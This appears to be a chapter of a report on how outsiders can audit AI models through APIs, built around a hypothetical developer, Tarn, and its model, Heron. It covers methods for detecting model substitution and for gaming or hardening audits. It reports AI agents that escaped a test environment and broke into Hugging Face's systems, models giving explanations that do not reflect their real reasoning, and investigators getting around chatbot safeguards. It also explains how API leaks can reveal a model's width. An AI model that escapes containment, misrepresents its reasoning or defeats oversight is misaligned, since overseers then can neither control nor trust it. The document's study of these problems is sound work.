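Black-box access also makes it hard to learn why a system passed or failed, partly because the auditor cannot test its components separately. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests and gets 10 harmful answers. Perhaps the model refused 900 and Tarn's filters stopped 90 of the other 100, or perhaps the model would have answered all 1,000 and the filters stopped 990. The auditor sees the same 10 answers either way. But if a fault switched off the filters, Heron would give 100 harmful answers in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

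This limits what Tarn can do with the findings. Casper and colleagues note that the main way to fix a model after a black-box test is to train it on the examples it got wrong, which may leave the underlying problem in place.

Results depend on the auditor's methods as well as on the model. A badly worded prompt can make a capable model look incapable, and the scoring can mislead too. Casper and colleagues cite research by Rylan Schaeffer and others showing that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow partly because of how they are scored. If a model doing sums with five-digit answers gets each digit right 60% of the time, it will get about 8% of whole answers right. At 90% per digit, it will get 59% right. An auditor who marks only whole answers would see a near-useless model become fairly competent, even though its accuracy on each digit rose by only half.

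A system may also pass a fairness test by approving men and women at the same rate, yet reason about them in ways that Tarn's customers would find objectionable. That reasoning could show up in later decisions about different applicants.

An auditor can change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes, but this does not show why it changed. Suppose Heron screens job applicants, and its score for one of them falls when the auditor changes the postcode. Heron may be treating the postcode as a sign of income, or it may be lowering the score because the new postcode is three hundred miles from the applicant's current job. The test shows only that the change affected this application. Casper and colleagues report that many explanation methods of this kind do not reliably identify causes.

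Asking Heron to explain its decisions is no better. Casper and colleagues say that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached those decisions. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, because a model can produce a convincing reason without an accurate record of what caused its answer.

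### The API and the product

Even when a developer is honest, its API may differ from its app. Claude, for example, switches models automatically only in the app. API customers also often start with a model that has less built around it and add their own system prompt, tools and filters.

An API test can miss the effect of web search, for example. Anthropic's update on its election safeguards says that Claude doesn't know about events after its training data ends unless it finds them through search. The company therefore tested whether election questions triggered a search, using more than 600 variations of about 200 prompts. API customers have to add the search tool themselves. An auditor who forgot to add it would test only what Claude learned in training, while a voter using the app might get an answer based on that morning's news.

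In January 2024, about fifty election officials, researchers and other specialists tested five models' answers to voters' questions through the developers' APIs. The organisers conceded in the Las Vegas Sun that APIs do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but pointed out that chatbots and other services are built on them. A Meta spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2024), called the findings "meaningless" because they did not match what a person would normally see. He added that developers using Meta's model should read a guide on responsible use, but was not sure whether it mentioned elections.

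Meta had a point about its own chatbot, but if other companies were building products for voters on the same model, perhaps without any advice on elections, the API results were some evidence about those products. A follow-up suggested that the consumer versions had problems too. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports a test of six questions on the free versions of four chatbots. The testers had already sent these questions to the companies as examples of ones their models had answered badly. ChatGPT and Claude still failed to direct voters as their makers' policies promised. Six questions that models had already answered badly cannot be used to estimate an error rate, but the failures showed that the policies were not working reliably.

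More recent testers have used the chatbot products directly. For *AI and Elections*, published by the States United Democracy Center in August 2026, testers did this with different kinds of accounts. This comes closer to a voter's experience but is harder to do on a large scale.

The same argument arose again before the American midterm elections of November 2026, over a much larger test commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Its founder, Gardner, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that by late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products. They took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. This is a sensible way to find out what people want to know, although people may phrase things differently when asking a chatbot.

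In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The overall share of questions without a usable answer would therefore depend on how many users asked in Spanish. It would be about 16% if a tenth of them did and 23% if half did.

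Anthropic questioned the result for Claude. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

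The app and the API do differ, so Anthropic's explanation was reasonable in principle. But if the web results were comparable, missing safeguards cannot account for most of Claude's errors. A lack of web search is also unlikely to explain the test results as a whole, because the answers averaged about ten citations each, though it could have affected one product.

An auditor could settle the matter by asking both versions of Claude the same questions on the same day and recording the settings. The test would need to be fairly large. If each version answered a hundred questions, a drop in the error rate from 33% on the API to 15% in the app would stand out, but a drop from 33% to 28% could easily be chance.

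## Can an outsider check a model's size or identity through an API?

Tarn says that its API serves Heron, the 400-billion-parameter model it tested in March. An auditor with only an API key could try to estimate the model's size from the API's outputs, or check its identity by comparing those outputs with the genuine model's. But size estimates are still rough, and the best identity tests need a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders lack for a closed model like Heron.

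### Measuring a model's width

Two 2024 papers independently showed how to measure a closed model's width, which is the number of values each layer passes to the next for each token. The papers are *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta.

Both teams exploited the model's last layer, which turns a few thousand internal values into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Software then converts the scores into probabilities. Because so many scores come from so few values, the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and a width of 2, meaning that it computes two internal values, a and b, for each prompt. Its last layer gives the three words scores of a, b and a + b. Across many prompts, the third score would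 always equal the sum of the other two. An outsider who saw this pattern could conclude that only two quantities were varying independently, so the width was almost certainly 2.

With a real model, the researchers collect lists of scores for thousands of prompts and count how many are independent, meaning that no combination of the other lists could produce them. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches the model's width, then stops. Rounding errors make the count slightly imprecise. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues counted 2,047.

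Commercial APIs did not provide full lists of scores. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus to the score of any token they chose. The researchers gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was already most likely. They then read the four log-probabilities, subtracted the bonus and moved on to the next four tokens.

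With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths.

Finlayson and colleagues measured the width of another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the measured width. This guess is shaky because the width of babbage-002 is not a power of two, and Google's open model Gemma 2 27B has a width of 4,608, which is within the measured range.

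Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues had hoped that providers would leave it available, because customers could use it to detect unannounced changes to a model. A developer could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding random noise to its last layer that barely affected its predictions.

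### From width to size

Suppose that Tarn still allowed this kind of measurement and had not tampered with it. The auditor would know Heron's width but not its size. For a conventional model, a good approximation is

N = 12 × L × d²

where N is the number of parameters, L the number of layers and d the width. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens and has about 4d² parameters, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and has about 8d².

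The auditor cannot determine the number of layers, L, from the scores. If Heron's width were 16,384, it would have about 406 billion parameters with 126 layers but only about 193 billion with 60. The auditor could still rule out some combinations of width and layer count. With a width of 8,192, a conventional model would need about 500 layers to reach 400 billion parameters, far more than developers normally use.

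But Heron may be a mixture-of-experts model, in which case each expert is another copy of the feed-forward part. With the same width of 8,192 and 60 layers, a conventional model has about 48 billion parameters, while one with twelve full-sized experts in every layer has about 403 billion. Meta's original LLaMA 13B and Llama 4 Maverick both have a width of 5,120, but Maverick has 400 billion parameters.

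### Estimates from price, speed and memory

Larger models need more computation for each token, so price and speed are another clue to a model's size. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives speeds and prices for two open models at their fastest, excluding one provider that uses custom chips. Llama 3 8B produced about 400 tokens a second at 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B produced about 150 a second at 90 cents. Because the larger model cost only 4.5 times as much, an auditor who assumed that price was proportional to size would have estimated that it had 36 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. A better formula would still require guesses about the company's hardware, its profit margin and how many requests it processes together. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more.

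Li instead measures how many obscure facts a model knows. Developers keep finding ways to get more reasoning ability from the same number of parameters, but a model can't work out the founding year of a small museum by reasoning, so it has to store it. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found no significant sign that newer ones knew more than older ones of the same size. In mixture-of-experts models, knowledge tracked the total number of parameters more closely than the number active for each token.

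Li scored models on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity and used 93 open models to work out how scores relate to size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Some were much further off, with Nemotron 70B estimated at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

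Li's 90% intervals therefore run from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. If Heron scored as expected for 400 billion parameters, its interval would run from 125 billion to 1.3 trillion. Halving a model's size lowers its expected score by less than five points, and differences in how readily models admit ignorance can easily change the score by more than that. With reasoning switched off, Li's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 are about 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion. The later models refused to answer far more often, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so Li doesn't think the models shrank.

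*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it remembers famous texts. The method gives a model short fragments of 37 works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and asks for the next word. Larger models remember more. For conventional open models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound. In tests on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, with no obvious way to tell how close it was.

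| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |

The lower bounds are compatible with the estimates, since a model with 2.2 trillion parameters has at least 111 billion. But the two methods give different size rankings. Nikolić's point estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, before it is converted into a cautious bound, is about seven times the one for GPT-4.1, while Li's estimate for Opus 4.6 is slightly lower than Li's for GPT-4.1. Li's intervals overlap so much that either order is possible.

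A developer that wanted to mislead could defeat either method. Nikolić points out that training a model to forget famous books, perhaps for copyright reasons, would make it look smaller. These methods could expose a gross exaggeration, such as a 10-billion-parameter model sold as having 400 billion, but they could not show that a developer had replaced Heron with a model half its size. An outsider could infer little about what Heron can do even from an exact parameter count.

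### Comparing answers with the genuine model's

An auditor can directly test whether an API serves the named model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat this as a statistical question. For any prompt, a model has a certain probability of giving each possible answer. The auditor assumes at first that the API's probabilities match the named model's for every prompt, then looks for evidence that they differ for at least some.

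A company might serve a different model to save money, or because the right one is overloaded. It might also quantize the model, storing each parameter less precisely. Heron's weights would take up 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 400 at 8 bits. Quantization can slightly change the model's answers and perhaps its safety, but even a perfect count of the parameters would miss it, because the number of parameters stays the same.

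Differences like these are common among companies that host open models. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's API for one model) for Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. Eleven endpoints differed, though a difference could come from quantization, other software choices or a different model.

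Their test compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the API and one from a trusted copy. It measures how often two answers have the same token in the same position, both within each collection and between them. If the API serves the right model, answers from different collections should be about as similar as answers from the same one. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the collections and measures again, to see how large a difference in similarity could arise by chance.

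Cai and colleagues tested this method and several others, mostly on open models and their quantized versions, and looked for ways to defeat each method.

| Method | Result | What defeats it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | About 50% accuracy in telling quantized models from originals, the same as guessing | Quantization | Thousands of answers from the genuine model |
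| Ask the model what it is | Answers named a model family or developer, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time | A system prompt with a false name | Nothing |
| Model equality testing | Poor for small models, better for large ones | Quantizing only 20% of the answers | Answers from the genuine model to the same prompts |
| Compare benchmark scores | Quantized models scored almost the same as originals | Sending recognised benchmark questions to the genuine model | The genuine model's scores |
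| Compare log-probabilities | The strongest signal, though hardware and software also cause small differences | Withholding log-probabilities | A copy of the weights |

Substituting a different model is easier to detect than quantizing the same one. In earlier research, the classifier that failed on quantized models told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with about 80%. Benchmarks can miss a substitution because a cheaper version can also score well. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized, and the quantized version did better on GPQA Diamond. A company that hasn't disclosed its temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, can also blame a low score on that setting.

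Checking for identical answers failed as an alternative to statistics when Cai and colleagues tried it with 100 prompts on several commercial services. They told the software always to pick the likeliest token, which in theory makes the same model always write the same answer. The answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models, probably because chips and software handle rounding differently.

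### When only some requests go elsewhere

A dishonest company need not replace the model for everyone. Suppose it sends a randomly chosen share r of requests to a substitute. For any prompt, the API's probabilities are then

P(API) = (1 − r) × P(genuine) + r × P(substitute)

and subtracting the genuine model's probabilities gives

P(API) − P(genuine) = r × [P(substitute) − P(genuine)]

If a provider sends only a fraction r of requests to a substitute model, the average difference the auditor is looking for shrinks to r times its full size. Random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so a test that compares averages needs about 1/r² times as many samples as it would if every request were substituted. At 10% substitution, that is about 100 times as many.

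For example, suppose the genuine model includes a bulleted list in 50% of its answers and the substitute in 70%. If the substitute answers every request, the auditor needs about 50 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the substitute answers only one request in ten, the overall share of answers with a list is 52%, and the auditor needs about 4,900 answers.

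Cai and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. When 20% of a provider's answers came from a quantized model, model equality testing flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

### Looking for odd answers

An auditor can do better by looking for individual answers that the genuine model would be very unlikely to write. If a substitute model handles 10% of requests, it writes about 20 of every 200 answers. If several of those are unlikely enough, the auditor may notice them even though the averages have barely changed.

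Checking a model through an API is difficult because honest companies also change a model's answers by choosing different temperatures, discouraging repetition or adding their own system prompts. They usually don't document these changes. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a three-step test designed to allow for them.

1. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the named model and measures how surprising each token is, using the negative logarithm of its probability. Subtracting the amount of surprise that the model's own probabilities would lead one to expect, and dividing the total by its standard deviation, gives a score for the whole answer. A typical answer scores about 0, and a score above 3 is very unusual.
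2. The auditor recalculates the scores at many temperatures and keeps the one that brings their total closest to zero. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this removes much of their effect. A substitute's answers tend to stay unusual at any temperature.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. To decide how many are too many, the auditor generates answers with the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and sets a limit that each would exceed no more than about 5% of the time. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

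Mei and colleagues tested API-TAIL on two open models that many companies host, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. For each of the 26 ordinary endpoints they treated as honest, at most 6.9% of simulated audits raised a false alarm. They created dishonest endpoints by replacing some answers with real answers from other models. When 10% of answers were replaced, an audit of 200 requests had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. In the comparisons they ran, an adapted version of model equality testing detected nothing at 10% substitution. Each API-TAIL audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics chip.

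It worked least well when the substitute was similar to the genuine model. When the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 10% of requests, the chance of detection ranged from 33% to 69% in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, which used longer answers from the developer's own platform, the chance never exceeded 7%, even when the older model answered a quarter of the requests. This weakness matters to an auditor of Heron because Tarn might well serve an earlier or later version.

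The test also depends on what the auditor counts as legitimate. Mei and colleagues counted some quantized versions as legitimate, whereas Cai and colleagues treated quantization as a form of substitution. Endpoints that used only 4 bits per parameter passed almost every API-TAIL audit with short answers. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, although it may have been running the right weights. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which changes would make Tarn's claim false.

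### Checking a closed model

API-TAIL needs the genuine model's weights to score the API's answers, and model equality testing needs a trusted source of the genuine model's answers. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so these tests are well suited to checking companies that host other developers' models. An auditor of Heron doesn't have its weights. If Tarn supplied the reference answers, the auditor would have to trust Tarn that they came from the genuine model.

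The auditor could still compare the API's current outputs with its past ones. Finlayson and colleagues found that the patterns in a model's scores that reveal its width also act as a signature. In their experiments with small open models, even neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run had different signatures. If Heron's scores changed but its signature didn't, Tarn had probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the signature changed too, Tarn had probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. But collecting a signature requires API features that providers have since restricted.

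A model's wrong answers are a cruder signature, but checking them requires only text. Li counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to obscure questions that both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, while a typical pair of models from different companies never did. The auditor could record Heron's mistakes in March and ask the same questions in December. The evidence is thin, however, because the comparisons within model families involved only 7 to 71 questions that both models got wrong, and GPT-5 and Grok 4, which come from different companies, gave the same wrong answer on 38% of theirs.

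Comparisons over time can show only that the API has changed. If Tarn was already serving a substitute in March, the auditor would have recorded the substitute's behaviour as Heron's.

The auditor could do more with Tarn's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a hidden mark in the summaries of a model's reasoning that users see. Before release, a trusted auditor gets access to the model, uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the words in its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes its summaries use those words more often. Later, the auditor can check for the mark by counting those words in a published summary, using only the key. In tests on four small open models, this method detected between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, with a 1% false-alarm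 rate.

Rewriting the summaries made the mark harder to detect, and average detection fell to 79% in one test. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitutes to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the forgeries were accepted as genuine. Even a genuine mark shows only which model wrote the summary. Tarn could have a cheap model write the answer and Heron write the few sentences of summary beside it.

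Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test yet works reliably against a determined provider. They see more promise in attestation, in which the hardware signs evidence of which program and weights it ran, but attestation also requires the provider's cooperation.

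## Can a developer change what the auditor sees?

A company that substitutes a cheaper model has to do it for many customers to save much money, but a developer that wants to pass an audit only has to change the answers the auditor receives, which may be a few thousand out of billions. Nobody has publicly documented an AI developer doing this to a safety auditor. However, a carmaker did it to emissions regulators for years, and companies have done milder versions on AI leaderboards and in response to government scrutiny of online adverts.

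### Between the question and the answer

Every query to Heron passes through Tarn's servers, so Tarn can affect the result at several points. Honest companies have ordinary reasons to do so at each one.

| What Tarn controls | Ordinary use | Use against an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising who is asking | Giving vetted security researchers fewer restrictions | Marking the auditor's requests for special handling |
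| Choosing which model replies | Sending easy questions to a cheaper model | Sending the auditor's questions to a safer model |
| Adding hidden instructions | Setting the tone of a customer service assistant | Making Heron unusually cautious during the audit |
| Filtering the answer | Blocking dangerous instructions for everyone | Blocking answers for the auditor that customers would get |
| Training before the test | Fixing a fault that users reported | Fixing only the examples that a known test contains |

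Finding a router or a hidden prompt therefore doesn't prove that Tarn is cheating. Giving the auditor a different version from the one customers get can also be legitimate, since auditors often ask for one without filters. Tarn deceives the auditor when it treats them differently from customers and lets them believe otherwise.

### An audit of loan decisions

Suppose Tarn also sells a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The auditor can send it applications but sees only a yes or no for each. The model passes only if its approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The auditor sends 4,000 applications, half from men and half from women.

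The model that Tarn's customers use would approve 1,200 of the men (60%) and 1,000 of the women (50%), so it would fail. Tarn recognises the audit and changes 100 of the women's refusals to approvals. The approval rate for women rises to 55%, and the model passes.

A fair model could have given the same 4,000 answers with none altered, so the auditor cannot tell from them whether they came from the model that customers use. Sending 40,000 applications would not help, because Tarn would change 1,000 answers instead of 100.

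Researchers call this kind of deception fairwashing. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that if the auditor's only source is an interface the company controls, the auditor cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness rule. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that the minimum number of answers the company has to change is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In Tarn's case, that is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 answers. In an audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide an excess of one percentage point.

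The argument holds only if Tarn can tell which applications come from the auditor. Otherwise Tarn would have to change its decisions for real customers too, which would make the model fairer. Tarn must also know roughly what the auditor is measuring, and the auditor must have no other evidence of how the model treats customers and no independent knowledge of what the model's answers should be.

The false answers must also be consistent with each other. The auditor would become suspicious if the same application, sent twice, got different answers, or if raising an applicant's income turned an approval into a rejection. How hard it is to avoid such contradictions depends on the model. If Tarn had said that it approves everyone with a credit score above 600 and nobody else, one approval at 580 would expose it. A large neural network can follow far more complicated rules, so almost any pattern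 of answers is plausible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company using such a model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, even if the regulator knows what type of model it is.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested a similar problem in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,500 small yes-or-no models and created false responses by reporting a model's answer to a different, similar input. They then trained a detector to tell false responses from real ones. When the detector saw only the inputs and the yes-or-no answers, its AUROC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect) stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. The score improved when the detector had access to the models' internal values.

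Heron writes whole paragraphs, which gives the auditor more chances to notice a faked answer. But safety test results are often just yes or no, such as whether Heron's attack code worked. If Heron fails all two hundred hacking tasks, the auditor can't tell from the failures whether Tarn substituted a weaker model. A success would be much more trustworthy, because Tarn has no reason to fake evidence against itself.

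### What companies have done

Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests in this way. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had sold about 482,000 diesel cars in America with software that detected laboratory tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept giving clean results.

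In a more recent case, Japanese regulators worried about scams on Facebook and Instagram were checking for them by searching Meta's public Ad Library. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), internal documents show that Meta staff identified the search terms the library's Japanese users relied on, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent adverts they found. One stated aim was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such adverts in a week, and a prominent legislator praised the improvement.

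Meta denied that this was misleading, on the grounds that it removed the adverts from its platforms as well as the library. This differs from Volkswagen's case because each deletion protected somebody. But deleting the scams that particular searches returned also made those searches a poor guide to how many scams remained elsewhere. This is the closest documented case to a technology company manipulating a regulator's test, although the regulators were not auditing an AI model.

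The best-known AI case involves LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a leaderboard that shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and ranks the models by which answers users prefer. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style. The public version ranked about 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

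Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The comparison was more misleading than concealed. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later made a stronger accusation. In an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the published Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

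Companies can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that companies did not have to publish all their scores. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard. They also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Because scores vary this much by chance, a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score can rank higher without having a better model.

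The more entries there are, the more luck inflates the winner's score. If random variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical entries will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That would remove the effect of luck only if the published score excluded the votes the company used to choose its winner.

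Singh and colleagues also measured the benefit of training for a known test. They fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other tasks. A company could get this benefit by training on its users' questions, without intending to deceive anyone.

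### Evidence and opportunity

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite research from the 2024 European Parliament elections that found significant differences between what TikTok's official API returned and what users saw. Manipulation could explain these differences, but so could errors or legitimate differences between the API and the app.

Sometimes a developer can shape what outsiders learn, even if there is no evidence that it abused that power. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. These terms made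 OpenAI's account hard to check, but they don't show that it was false.

There is no documented case of a developer manipulating what a safety auditor sees, but this is only mildly reassuring. Volkswagen sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests for about six years before regulators exposed it, and a developer that manipulated an API audit well would leave no trace in the model's answers. Auditors therefore need evidence beyond the results of tests the developer knows about.

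### Hiding the auditor

The simplest way for an auditor to avoid special treatment is to hide its identity from the developer. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced information that could assist an attacker after the investigators got around their safeguards. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI.

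This kind of test catches a developer that behaves well only for declared auditors, but an unusual set of questions can make an account stand out. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after the GAO tests ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Auditors also can't use public accounts to test a model before release, when the results could still affect the decision to release it.

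New questions help an auditor when a developer has trained its model on a known test. The GAO investigators began with prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, but improvised follow-ups then succeeded. An auditor who had relied on the published prompts alone would have reported a clean result. The companies had not necessarily trained on those prompts, because a persistent human attacker is harder to stop anyway.

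Sending the questions one at a time can help too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that manipulation is easier when the company sees every question before answering any. In the loan example, Tarn could no longer look through all 4,000 applications and pick the 100 most convenient refusals to change, but it could still use a fairer model from the first application onwards.

### Checking answers the auditor already knows

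An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can mix them into the test. In the loan audit, these could be 50 applications that ordinary customers had submitted earlier and whose results the auditor had recorded. If Tarn can't recognise them, each has a 100 in 4,000 chance of being one of the answers it changes. The chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − 100/4,000)^50 = 72%

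With only ten such checks, the chance would be 22%. If Tarn could recognise half of the 50 checks and avoid changing them, the chance would be about 47%.

Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make this more effective. The auditor and the company first agree on a much larger set of cases than the auditor needs. The company answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that prevents the company from changing its answers later. The auditor then picks a random sample and retrieves those answers by private information retrieval, a form of encryption that hides from the company which answers the auditor looked up. Retrieval takes about an eighth of a second for a one-gigabyte database.

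Suppose Tarn had to answer 40,000 loan applications, from which the auditor would secretly choose 4,000 at random. To have a 95% chance of passing, Tarn would have to change about 1,500 answers instead of 100. It would need to overcorrect slightly, in case the sample looked less fair than the whole set. The share of false answers would rise only from 2.5% to about 3.7%, so fifty checks would catch Tarn about 85% of the time instead of 72%.

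In Godinot and colleagues' experiments, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. It helped much less on an online hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of cases and the original gap was under one percentage point. Even with 50 checks, the auditor would very rarely have noticed the manipulation there.

An advance commitment like this binds Tarn to its answers but does not prove which model gave them. Tarn could run a fairer model on all 40,000 applications, and the auditor could detect the substitution only through the checks with known answers. The method also works only if both sides can list the questions beforehand. An auditor trying to get around Heron's safeguards chooses each message after reading the last reply, so Tarn cannot prepare the answers in advance.

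### Comparing the audit with public use

The auditor can also compare the special audit interface with the public product. If both gave the same loan decisions apart from occasional accidental errors, the auditor would have much better evidence that the audit reflected real use. West Virginia University's road tests worked in a similar way.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues designed a version for cases where the two sources don't match perfectly. In their example, the audit interface uses an applicant's gender, but the auditor has to guess it from names in the other source. The guesses are right 94.2% of the time, so 127 comparisons with an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches. If the company gave false answers in 10% of cases, the auditor would expect about 19. In an experiment with census data, 127 comparisons out of 750 queries gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting manipulation.

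The auditor must measure the normal error rate independently. If Tarn supplied the figure, it could claim that 15% of comparisons usually fail, and its false answers would look like ordinary errors. An auditor may also be compromised. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a company that secretly works with one auditor in a group to corrupt the group's pooled results.

Comparing two versions of Heron is harder than comparing loan decisions, because Heron's answers vary from one attempt to the next and its API and app may differ for legitimate reasons. The auditor would need many answers from each version and statistical tests like those used to detect model substitution.

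### Logs, insiders and penalties

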